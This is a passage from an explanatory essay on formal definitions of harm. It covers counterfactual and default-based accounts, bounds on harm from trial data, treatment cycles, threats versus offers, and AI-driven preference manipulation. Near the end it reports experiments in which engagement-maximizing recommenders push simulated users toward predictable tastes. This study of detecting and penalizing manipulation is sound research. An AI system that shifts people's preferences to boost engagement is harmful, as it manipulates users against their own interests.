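Richens and colleagues add the example of a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief. The thief harms the winner, but having half a jackpot isn't a bad state. The researchers also argue that the word "causes" implicitly involves a counterfactual, since the formal methods for deciding what caused what all rely on one.

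Johansson and Risberg propose that an event harms a person if it adversely affects her well-being. They don't analyze "adversely affects" because they think people understand it well enough to judge cases. But a designer who wants software to avoid harm needs something a computer can calculate.

### Harm compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues keep the counterfactual comparison but let the user choose what to compare with. Let *a* be the action the agent took, *x* the context and *y* the outcome. Let $\bar a$ be the default action, and let *U* measure how well off the person is. The harm is

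$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

The formula covers every outcome $y^*$ that the default action might have produced. It weights each by its probability, given what actually happened, and counts only those that would have left the person better off. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit. To find the *expected* harm of an action before anyone takes it, we average *h* over the action's possible outcomes.

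Their main example has two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

The harm calculation uses three independent patient traits. Half of the patients are robust, meaning they would recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. With treatment 1, a patient dies only if she is resistant and not robust, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. With treatment 2, she dies only if she is allergic, which also has a probability of 0.2. Both treatments therefore have a recovery rate of 80%.

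Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills patients who are both robust and allergic, and they would have recovered without treatment, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If we know that a patient died after treatment 2, the expected harm to her is 0.5, because there was an even chance that she was robust.

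The table gives the figures per 100 patients. The last column uses treatment 1 as the default instead, as a hospital might if that were its standard of care.

| Action | Patients who recover | Expected harm against no treatment | Expected benefit against no treatment | Expected harm against treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 10 | 40 | 16 |

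With the new default, withholding treatment has an expected harm of 0.3 per patient. This is the probability (0.5 × 0.6) that a patient is neither robust nor resistant, so that treatment 1 would have saved her. With the old default, withholding treatment had a harm of 0 for the same patients and drugs.

In every row, benefit minus harm equals the change in recovery. Treatment 2 gains 40 patients and loses 10, while treatment 1 gains 30 and loses none. An agent that cares only about recovery is indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the utility:

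$$V = U - \lambda h$$

When the default is no treatment, any positive weight λ makes treatment 1 the better choice.

They applied this to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model that predicts symptom relief from the daily dose. The model came from a combined analysis of randomized trials, and the default was a dose of zero. Average relief was greatest at 19.3 mg a day, but with λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. They found that a dose below the optimum could reduce expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the drug's effect, or halve it while giving up only 0.2%. "Harm" here means that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug, so the result doesn't cover side effects such as weight gain.

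Penalizing harm also differs from penalizing risk. In another of their examples, Alice has an investment whose return averages $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and hand back $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

An assistant that maximizes Alice's average return multiplies her investment by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the $10 trade, because the trade wouldn't reduce her exposure to the market. If the weight on variance is high enough, it cancels the investment, which leaves Alice $30 worse off on average than the trade would. An assistant that penalizes harm makes the trade once the weight on harm, λ, exceeds about 12, because the extra $10 leaves Alice better off whatever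 the market does.

Adjusting the reward, for instance by penalizing deaths after treatment 2 more heavily, can't reliably produce the same behavior. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any objective computed only from contexts, actions and outcomes, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes that makes needlessly harmful choices optimal. Retraining the agent on the same objective after the change doesn't help.

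### Direct harm and total harm

The formula on its own gives the wrong result in cases of pre-emption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. If the default is that Alice doesn't steal, Bob loses his clubs in both worlds and the calculated harm is zero.

Richens and colleagues deal with this by measuring *path-specific harm*, which counts an action's effects along only some causal paths. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, by taking his clubs, and indirectly, by stopping Eve from stealing them. To measure the direct harm, we change Alice's action to the default but keep Eve's actual behavior, which was not to steal. Bob then keeps his clubs, so the theft harmed him.

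But the direct harm isn't always the one that matters. They compare two cases with the same causal structure:

- Bob has $2, and Alice steals $1 from him. Otherwise Eve, a better thief, would have stolen both dollars.
- Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob to give him a painless death.

In each case, score Bob's best outcome as 2, the actual outcome as 1 and the outcome Alice prevented as 0. The total harm is zero, since Bob would have scored 0 without Alice. The direct harm is 2 − 1 = 1. Richens and colleagues use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shooting, because preventing the torture was Alice's reason for firing. That matches most people's judgment, but it means the causal model doesn't determine which kind of harm to use.

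### Harm compared with a default utility

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern start from the outcome instead. They assign a utility between 0 and 1 to each outcome and choose a default utility *d*, which can depend on the context. They ask whether the act caused an outcome with utility below *d*.

Their notion of cause is *contrastive*: one act rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. Suppose someone did *x* and the outcome was *o*. Doing *x* rather than *x′* caused *o* rather than *o′* if three conditions hold:

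1. The act *x* and the outcome *o* both actually happened.
2. There are some other variables, possibly none, such that if we hold them at their actual values and change *x* to *x′*, the outcome changes to *o′*.
3. The cause has no unnecessary parts.

If no variables need holding fixed, this is ordinary but-for causation, in which the outcome would not have happened without the act. Holding variables fixed extends the definition to causes in cases of pre-emption.

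The act *x* then harms the person if there is an alternative act *x′* that meets these conditions and

$$u(o) < d \qquad\text{and}\qquad u(o) < u(o')$$

The actual outcome has to be below the default, and it has to be worse than the contrasting outcome. For *strict harm*, they add a condition about what would really have happened if the person had done *x′* and nothing had been held fixed. Calling that outcome *o″*, they require

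$$u(o) \le u(o'')$$

So an act isn't strictly harmful compared with an alternative that would really have turned out worse.

A default outcome alone would not be enough to define harm. Suppose a patient has a disease for which surgery can only bring temporary relief. If the default is good health, even a successful operation leaves him worse off than that. But no available alternative would have left him better off, so the surgery doesn't harm him.

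Whether an action counts as harm also depends on the available alternatives. In the river case, if Veronica could only break Betty's arm or let her drown, the rescue didn't harm Betty. If Veronica could have saved her without injury, the rescue did harm her with a default of being safe and unhurt, but not with a default of drowning. Beckers and colleagues find the drowning default quite defensible, since Betty presumably cared only about getting out alive.

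*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses the default-utility approach to show how designers could define harm in a safety specification. It describes the default as the expected or "normal" utility in the situation.

### Four test cases

Batman's heart attack shows what holding a variable fixed can do. Let *H* be 1 if he has a heart attack, *C* be 1 if a cannonball hits him, and *D* be 1 if he dies. Let *S* be 1 if the heart attack kills him and *K* be 1 if the cannonball does. Then

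$$S = H, \qquad K = C \wedge \neg S, \qquad D = S \vee K$$

In words, the cannonball kills Batman only if the heart attack hasn't already done so, and he dies if either kills him. The cannonball did not kill him, so *K* was 0. If we hold *K* at 0 and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him if the default is being alive. Richens and colleagues' formula gives a total harm of zero, but a positive direct harm if we leave out the path through the cannonball.

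Both definitions can avoid counting Batman's decision to keep the golf clubs as a harm to Robin. Richens and colleagues would make keeping the clubs the default action. Beckers and colleagues would set the default utility at Robin's well-being without new clubs, so he doesn't fall below it. If Robin were Batman's caddy and received new clubs every season, Beckers and colleagues would choose a default that includes the clubs, so keeping them would harm him. Richens and colleagues similarly find harm when a shop clerk withholds clubs that the customer has already paid for.

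Beckers and colleagues also consider a diner who decides not to tip. They count this as harm in the US, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always receive them, but not in European countries where waiters don't expect a tip. The causal model is the same in both places, so the different verdicts come entirely from the default.

In the fourth case, an autonomous car finds a stationary car ahead on the highway. Its software assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, and the crash is 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. If it had done nothing, Bob would have suffered a much worse injury. Bob says he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him.

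Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car. Bob did not hit the stationary car, and if we hold that fact fixed but suppose that the car hadn't steered into the fence, he is unhurt. With a default utility of 1, steering into the fence therefore harmed him. But without the steering he would really have hit the stationary car, so steering didn't strictly harm him compared with doing nothing. If the car could also have alerted Bob, and he is right about his driving, an alert would have left him unhurt, so steering strictly harmed him compared with alerting him.

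With a default action, the measured harm depends on which action is the default. Compared with doing nothing, steering into the fence has a total harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.5. Suppose the default is instead to alert Bob, who would then escape unhurt with probability *q* and otherwise hit the stationary car. Steering into the fence now has an expected harm of 0.5*q* and an expected benefit of 0.5(1 − *q*). It is the better choice whenever *q* is below one half, but it has some expected harm unless *q* is zero.

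| Case | Counterfactual comparative account | Default action | Default utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | No harm | No total harm, but direct harm | Harm |
| Golf clubs | Harm | No harm if keeping them is the default | No harm if the default is having no new clubs |
| No tip | Harm | Harm if tipping is the default | Harm if the default includes a tip |
| Car hits fence | No harm, if the car would otherwise have done nothing | No total harm against doing nothing; possible harm against alerting Bob | Harm, but strict harm only if an alert would have saved him |

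### What each group says about the other

Beckers and colleagues object that under Richens and colleagues' definition, performing the default action can never count as harm. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who gives the recommended drug to a patient who is allergic to it would not count as harming the patient.

Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and doesn't have to be morally right. Any action is harmless compared with itself. If treatment 1 were no longer available, treatment 2 might be the right choice because it raises recovery from 50% to 80%, but its expected harm compared with no treatment would still be 0.1.

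This answers the objection as far as the formula is concerned. But the user has to switch defaults from case to case, and a user who already knows which verdict seems right can usually find a default that produces it.

Beckers and colleagues have a similar worry about path-specific harm, since the user can also adjust the result by choosing the paths. They want a principled way to choose them. Richens and colleagues answer that researchers already make such choices when they measure treatment effects. For example, if patients in a trial's control group receive extra care, a researcher has to decide whether to count that care as part of the comparison.

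Richens and colleagues mainly object to the variables that Beckers and colleagues hold fixed. They describe a drowning soldier whose officer stands on the riverbank. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays where he is, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

The officer could not have changed the outcome. But the first sharpshooter did not actually fire, and if we hold that fixed and suppose that the officer attempted the rescue, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives. With survival as the default, the officer's decision therefore counts as harm. It even counts as strict harm, because the soldier would have been no better or worse off if the officer had actually attempted the rescue. This is the wrong answer, since the officer seems at most to have failed to help,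 even though the same step gave the right answer about Batman's heart attack.

A single default utility can also cause problems when two people affect the same victim. Suppose Alice has no obligation to give Bob her golf clubs and keeps them. Neither of them knows that Eve plans to rob Bob and would be too frightened to do it if he were holding a club. Eve then robs him. For the robbery to count as harm, the default has to be higher than Bob's well-being after it. But then Alice's decision also counts as harm, because Bob would have avoided the robbery if she had given him the clubs. Someone could use a different default utility for each person's act, but that would come close to choosing default actions.

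In another example, Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve replaces it out of pity. If the default is what Bob had at the start, he does not end up below it, so the theft did no harm. Richens and colleagues find a direct harm equal to the stolen amount, but they too have to leave out the path through Eve's gift, because the total harm is zero.

Richens and colleagues also criticize a later version of the rival definition, which measures harm by comparing each outcome with the best available alternative. Treatment 1 then counts as harmful, because some of the patients who die after it would have survived with treatment 2. In their model, these patients are resistant to treatment 1, not robust and not allergic to treatment 2, so the harm is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16. Treatment 2 also gets 0.16, because 80% of the allergic patients would have survived with treatment 1. A simple average over patients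 therefore does not distinguish the treatments, although only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived without it. Beckers and colleagues sometimes weight cases differently, but Richens and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the weights.

Still, comparing with the best alternative makes sense in some situations. A doctor who can test for all three traits ought to give each patient the treatment that will save her, though it would be unfair to hold a doctor who can't test for them to the same standard.

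The default-action formula is easier to use in large models. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, deciding whether harm occurred becomes intractable as variables are added, but they expect most practical models to be small. Richens and colleagues point out that even their drug model has a continuous range of doses and outcomes, so nobody could check every alternative.

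### Nobody has a rule for the default

Each group treats the freedom to choose a default as an advantage of its definition, because people's judgments about harm vary with context. Neither gives a general rule for choosing the default.

In some applications, the purpose of the assessment suggests a default. For someone deciding whether to introduce a decision support system, a natural default is an expert working alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares the predictions experts make using such a system with those they would make alone, and lets the user set a limit on expected harm. Causal definitions of harm also need a baseline. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), for example, gives a causal definition of harm for AI agents that measures each decision against a baseline decision.

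Philosophers have looked for a more general way to choose the alternative an act is compared with. Norcross thinks the conversational context determines the appropriate alternative, and concludes that harm can't play a fundamental role in ethics. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, argues that a situation raises a particular question about a person's interests, and that only some alternatives are directly relevant to it. Carlson, in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, doubts that appealing to context solves the problem.

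Immerman's proposal, which compares an act with doing nothing to the person, comes closest to a fixed rule. Risberg and Johansson (2025) argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that the proposal fails when an agent performs several actions at once. AI systems often do this, so the objection would matter to a designer who wanted to use inaction as the default everywhere.

Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute over an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but misses one patient's operable tumor. The patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that a human would probably have found the tumor. The family compares the death with the outcome of a human diagnosis and says the system harmed the patient. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. Both sides can accept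 the same causal model and definition of harm, because they disagree only about the default.

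## Estimating harm from data, and cycles among treatments

Even if the family and the hospital agreed on a default, they couldn't learn from medical records how many patients the brain-scan system had harmed. That number depends on how each patient would have done under the default, and nobody can observe the same patient under both options. A randomized trial gives each option to a different group, so it shows how many patients recover under each option, but not which patients would have recovered under only one.

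The two treatments in Richens and colleagues' example would therefore look identical in a trial. For both, 50% of patients would recover without treatment and 80% with it, even though treatment 2 harms 10 patients in every 100 and treatment 1 harms none.

### Bounds from a two-by-two table

Let *h* be the number of patients per 100 who would recover untreated but die if treated. The totals in this table come from the trial, and the other cells follow by subtraction.

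| | Die if treated | Recover if treated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover untreated | *h* | 50 − *h* | 50 |
| Die untreated | 20 − *h* | 30 + *h* | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

No cell can be negative, so *h* is between 0 and 20. The number who benefit, 30 + *h*, is between 30 and 50, and benefit minus harm is always 30. In general, if a share $p_0$ recovers without the treatment and $p_1$ recovers with it, the share harmed satisfies

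$$\max(p_0 - p_1,\, 0) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min(p_0,\, 1 - p_1)$$

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that the data can't narrow this range, however large the trial. In his example, a website test finds that half of the users shown each version click. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have led half of the users to start clicking and the other half to stop. A change with no average effect may therefore still be harmful.

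Knowing more about each patient narrows the range. Suppose a hypothetical blood test splits the patients into two equal groups, and 90% of one group and 10% of the other would recover untreated. If allergies are equally common in both, 80% of each group recovers on treatment 2. By the formula, treatment 2 then harms 10% to 20% of the first group and 0% to 10% of the second, or 5 to 15 patients per 100 overall. With the same test, the range for treatment 1 would be 0 to 7 per 100. The two ranges overlap, but the trial now shows that treatment 2 harms some patients.

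A perfect blood test would give exactly 10 for treatment 2. Kallus shows that an exact answer requires this kind of certainty, where patients who look alike in the data all have the same outcome under at least one of the options.

Separating direct from indirect harm is even harder. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) considers a drug that affects health both directly and through its toxicity. To measure the direct harm, the paper compares standard care with taking the drug while toxicity stays at its level under standard care, a combination that may not occur in any patient in the trial. The paper also describes a population in which the direct effect harms half the people and toxicity harms the other half, but in each person the other effect cancels the harm, so the total harm is zero.

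### Three options for tuberculosis

With more than two options, counting who is better or worse off can produce a cycle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show this with a hypothetical choice between three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. They rank the outcomes from worst to best:

1. death within a year
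2. tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics
3. tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
4. latent tuberculosis
5. cure with side effects
6. cure without side effects

| Option | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 of patients get outcome 1, 5/6 get outcome 4 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get outcome 2, 1/2 get outcome 5 | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get outcome 3, 1/6 get outcome 6 | 3.5 |

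Strong antibiotics leave a patient worse off than no treatment only if she gets resistant tuberculosis (outcome 2) when she would have had latent tuberculosis without treatment (outcome 4). Let *p* be the share of patients who would die untreated and get outcome 2 on strong antibiotics. Half of all patients get outcome 2 on strong antibiotics, so the share harmed is 1/2 − *p* and the share who benefit is 1/2 + *p*. Only 1/6 would die untreated, so *p* is at most 1/6. Strong antibiotics therefore benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients. The same calculation gives the same range for weak antibiotics compared with strong ones.

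However, weak antibiotics leave most patients worse off than no treatment would. Without treatment, 5/6 of patients have latent tuberculosis. Weak antibiotics cure only 1/6 of patients and leave the rest with outcome 3, which is worse than latent tuberculosis. So at least 4/6 of patients are worse off on weak antibiotics. If the cured patients are exactly those who would have died without treatment, the share rises to 5/6.

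Suppose a hospital adopts a new option whenever it would benefit at least as many patients as it would harm, compared with current practice. The hospital starts with no treatment and switches to strong antibiotics. Those become the new baseline, so it switches to weak antibiotics. Compared with weak antibiotics, stopping treatment would benefit at least 2/3 of patients, so the hospital stops and is back where it began, even though every change met its rule. If it had kept no treatment as its baseline throughout, it would have adopted strong antibiotics and rejected weak ones.

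Better data would not remove the cycle. The six patients below match the trial results, and the healthier ones tend to do better on every option, a pattern Sawant and Stensrud consider plausible.

| Number of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Four of the six do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, four do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and four do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics.

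The hospital could give harm more weight than benefit, as "first, do no harm" suggests. If it counts each patient harmed more than twice as much as each patient who benefits, it never switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics. But a hospital that already uses them never gives them up. The extra weight stops the cycle by favoring whatever each hospital was already doing.

### Comparing averages instead

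Sawant and Stensrud trace the cycle to the fact that the rule counts a small benefit as much as a large one. Escaping death counts the same as escaping nausea. They prefer an *interventionist* definition of harm, on which a new treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the current one:

$$E[u(Y_{\text{new}})] < E[u(Y_{\text{current}})]$$

Here *Y* is the outcome under each treatment and *u* is the utility of that outcome. A trial can estimate both averages without anyone knowing how any individual patient would have done on the other treatment. Each treatment gets one number, so the ranking can't contain a cycle.

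The ranking now depends on the utility scale. If the ranks themselves serve as utilities, all three options tie at 3.5. Other scales that keep the outcomes in the same order break the tie in opposite directions:

| Utilities of outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

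The hospital still has a disputable choice to make, but it can at least ask patients how much worse one outcome is than another.

The cycle is a serious problem for rules that count people, but some rules that take harm into account avoid it. Suppose the hospital uses Richens and colleagues' harm penalty, with its current treatment as the default. That treatment causes no harm compared with itself, so a new one scores higher only if its average utility is higher. Average utility must therefore rise with every switch, so the switches can't lead back to the first treatment. In the tuberculosis case, all three treatments have the same average utility and every switch harms someone, so any positive penalty makes the hospital keep its current treatment.

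### What averages leave out

Average outcomes don't distinguish Richens and colleagues' two treatments, and they also don't show who causes the harm. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives the example of a judge who can release defendants before trial or impose cash bail. Suppose 5/6 of those released avoid rearrest, compared with 6/7 of those on bail, and the two outcomes are independent for each defendant. Bail then prevents the rearrest of 1/7 of defendants (14%) and causes the rearrest of 5/42 (12%). Bail leads to fewer rearrests on average, but a judge who thinks it is twice as bad for the state to cause a rearrest as to fail to prevent one would choose release.

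The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil use the same numbers in an objection. They imagine a choice between two games of Russian roulette, one with a 1 in 6 chance of death and the other with a 1 in 7 chance. The judge's weights would recommend the deadlier game, which is absurd. Koch and colleagues reply that weights, like ordinary utilities, can be sensible in one setting and foolish in another. That seems right, since the player has no reason to care which gun he would have survived.

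Koch and colleagues also argue that the three preferences don't contradict each other, because for someone who cares about counterfactuals, "strong antibiotics instead of nothing" and "strong antibiotics instead of weak ones" are different choices. If a hospital has to pick one treatment, they suggest ranking all the options together, which rules out cycles. If we count how often each treatment beats either of the others for the six patients above, all three tie at 6. If weak antibiotics go off the market, strong antibiotics beat no treatment by 4 to 2. The ranking is consistent, but it depends on which options are on the list. It also doesn't help a hospital that learns about new treatments one trial at a time and updates its standard of care after each.

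The limits of trial data are a bigger obstacle to using counterfactual harm. Koch and colleagues report an earlier proof that trial data are guaranteed to determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if that utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. With two options, any such utility ranks them the same way some ordinary utility would. So if a concern about harm would change the choice between two treatments in a way no ordinary utility could, a trial alone can't always show that the change is justified. In those cases, the decision-maker has to rely on the bounds or add an assumption.

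In some cases, a trial does determine the probability of harm exactly, perhaps when combined with non-experimental data. Sarvet and Stensrud consider such cases in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024). They show that if this probability is above zero, then among patients with the same treatment intention, either nobody could be harmed or nobody could benefit. Comparing average outcomes within each group then leads to the same decisions as using the probability of harm. The perfect blood test works in the same way, because patients who would recover anyway can only lose from treatment 2 and the others can only gain.

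Sawant and Stensrud have a good case against adopting treatments by counting how many people gain and lose relative to a baseline that keeps changing. They haven't shown that a concern for harm is irrational, and their argument doesn't refute the judge's reason for preferring release. But a hospital that acts on such a concern should report the range of possible harm as well as any single estimate.

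### Limiting harm over a series of decisions

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) uses the probability of harm to train treatment policies. In its opening example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Using medication the second time lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to 1/4.

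At each step *t*, they subtract a penalty from the outcome:

$$R_t = Y_t - \beta \cdot HR_t$$

$HR_t$ is the probability that the chosen action leads to a worse outcome than a reference action would for patients in the same state, and β sets its weight. A designer can instead limit total harm and maximize the outcome within that limit. Since $HR_t$ compares outcomes only at the current step, it misses harm that appears later, much as a stepwise baseline without rollouts does, although later outcomes still count towards the average.

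To get a single number for $HR_t$, Li and colleagues assume a correlation between each patient's outcomes under the two actions. The data can't reveal this correlation, and the harm rate can depend heavily on it. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 under either action, and the new action is better by 1 on average. Their formula gives a harm rate of 24% if the correlation is 0, 16% if it is 0.5 and about 1% if it is 0.9. They recommend trying a range of correlations.

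They tested the method on HIV treatment records for 8,916 synthetic patients. A policy trained to ignore harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. With β at 5 and an assumed correlation of 0, the average outcome fell to 5.11 and the harm rate to 8.1%. With an assumed correlation of 1, the harm rate was 11.3%. Their formula makes harm depend on the assumed correlation, but they report the same 26.8% harm rate at every correlation for the policy that ignored harm. They may have varied the assumption when training the policies but not when scoring them, in which case the true harm rates are less certain than they appear.

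### Inferring what harm an AI system expects

The same gap in the data limits what an observer can learn about an AI system's expectations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers a system that correctly predicts the effects of each decision it could make, and an observer who sees only its behavior and the results. The observer can bound the harm the system expects relative to a default decision, but usually can't determine it exactly.

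Suppose the system chooses a treatment that works for 80% of patients, while the default works for 50%. As in the two-by-two table, the system might predict that this choice will harm nobody, or that it will harm 20 patients in every 100. If it is trained only to maximize recoveries, it will choose the treatment either way. Because its decisions and their results are the same in both cases, an auditor would need evidence about the system's internal model of the world to tell which it predicted.

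## Influence and manipulation: what a person would have thought or done

Some influences seem wrong even when they leave nobody worse off, so a definition of harm doesn't cover them. To judge an influence, we need to know what the person would have thought or chosen without it. Philosophers faced a simpler version of this problem when they tried to explain what makes a proposal a threat.

### Threats and offers

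"Your money or your life" is a threat when a robber says it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion points out that the same words from a drug company might be a life-saving offer. In an influential 1969 article, Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers using a baseline, which he called the normal or expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than that baseline. Someone who refuses the robber gets shot, when normally she would keep both her money and her life. Someone who turns down a travel agent's vacation package gets no vacation, but she would not have had one anyway.

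"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats his slave every day for no reason, then one day promises to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now also demands a disagreeable task.

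| Who makes the proposal | Result of refusing | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with what ought to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber | Death | Threat | Threat |
| Slave owner | A beating | Offer | Threat |
| Drug supplier | No dose | Threat | Offer |

Nozick thinks all three are threats. When the two baselines differ, he uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, and the addict would rather have the usual sale. Michael Gorr proposed deciding every case by the recipient's preferences. But most customers would prefer free electricity, so by that test a power company that cuts off people who don't pay would be threatening them.

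Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), the usual starting point for later work, sets the baseline by what ought to happen. On his view, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than she ought to be, which often means that it would violate her rights. It coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice except to give in. Kiener's *Coercion* gives the example of someone who threatens to trample your flowers unless you kill a person. You can reasonably refuse, so the threat wouldn't excuse the killing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thinks several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue.

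A moral baseline has trouble explaining how legitimate force can be coercive. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the gunman, though she may be within her rights. Zimmerman objects that people argue over whether low wages are coercive because they want to know whether the wages are wrong. If we had to settle who wronged whom before calling anything coercive, calling the wages coercive couldn't help us decide whether they are wrong.

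Zimmerman prefers a baseline without moral content, but he rejects using the proposer's usual behavior, because a shop that raised its prices would then count as threatening its customers. He instead asks what the recipient could get if the proposer weren't interfering. Suppose an employer offers starvation wages to a destitute man on an island. If the employer also stops anyone from building boats, Zimmerman compares the wage with what the man could earn if he were free to leave, and judges the offer coercive.

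### People change their minds anyway

A recommender system or a chatbot can change what a person believes and wants, whereas a threat changes her options. The simplest baseline for judging a change in beliefs or wants is what she believed and wanted at the start. Carroll, Chan and colleagues reject this baseline in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) because people change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are good. For example, a news service changes its readers' beliefs by informing them, which is why they read it.

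Penalizing a news service for every change in a reader's opinions uses the starting-state baseline again and creates the same incentive to interfere. If the reader learns something from a friend, the service can lower its penalty by hiding articles that would confirm it. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* nevertheless investigates "stationary preferences" as an objective for recommenders.

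In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to estimate *natural shifts*, the changes in a user's preferences that would occur without the recommender. Ideally, they would observe someone who knew about all the available content and had full control over how her tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they use a recommender that picks items at random as a substitute.

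They don't measure how far apart two sets of preferences are. They take the items a user chose and ask how much less those items would have been worth to her if her preferences had shifted naturally:

$$D = \sum_t E\big[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{nat}}\big]$$

Here $x_t$ describes the item she chose at time *t*, $u_t$ represents her current preferences, and $u_t^{\text{nat}}$ represents her natural preferences, the ones she would have had by then with a random recommender. Multiplying $x_t$ by either set of preferences gives the item's value under them. If she watches a clip worth 0.9 under her current preferences and 0.2 under her natural ones, it adds 0.7 to *D*. The training objective in the experiments gives equal weight to the items' value under her current, initial and natural preferences.

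The experiments used simulated users, because nobody can directly observe a real person's true preferences. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes. They compared short-sighted recommenders, which maximize immediate engagement, with ones that use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time. The table shows the total value of the chosen items, averaged over 1,000 runs.

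| Recommender | With current preferences | With initial preferences | With natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, new objective | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, new objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by pushing nearly everyone towards one kind of taste. With their natural preferences, those users would have found its recommendations worse than worthless. The new objective fixed most of this, but engagement fell by about 30%, which seems more than the "slightly lower" the paper reports. The new recommenders were also trained on the measures used to score them, so their higher total is expected. Slightly more than half of the long-term recommender's improvement on the last two measures came from initial preferences, the baseline everyone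 agrees is crude.

A company would have to estimate all this from records of what people saw and chose. Carroll and colleagues assumed they knew how preferences lead to choices and trained a model on such records from 7,500 simulated users. A long-term recommender trained using this model still did much better with the new objective. Its true total across the three measures was 15.52, compared with 3.36 without that objective.

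Baselines are harder to set for long-standing users, because earlier recommendations have already changed their tastes. Predicting from their current tastes would mean treating those changes as natural. The researchers suggest inferring a user's original preferences from her later choices, then simulating a different recommender from her first day. The baseline then starts on that first day instead of in the present, similar to an initial inaction baseline rather than a stepwise one.

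### Something has to choose the order

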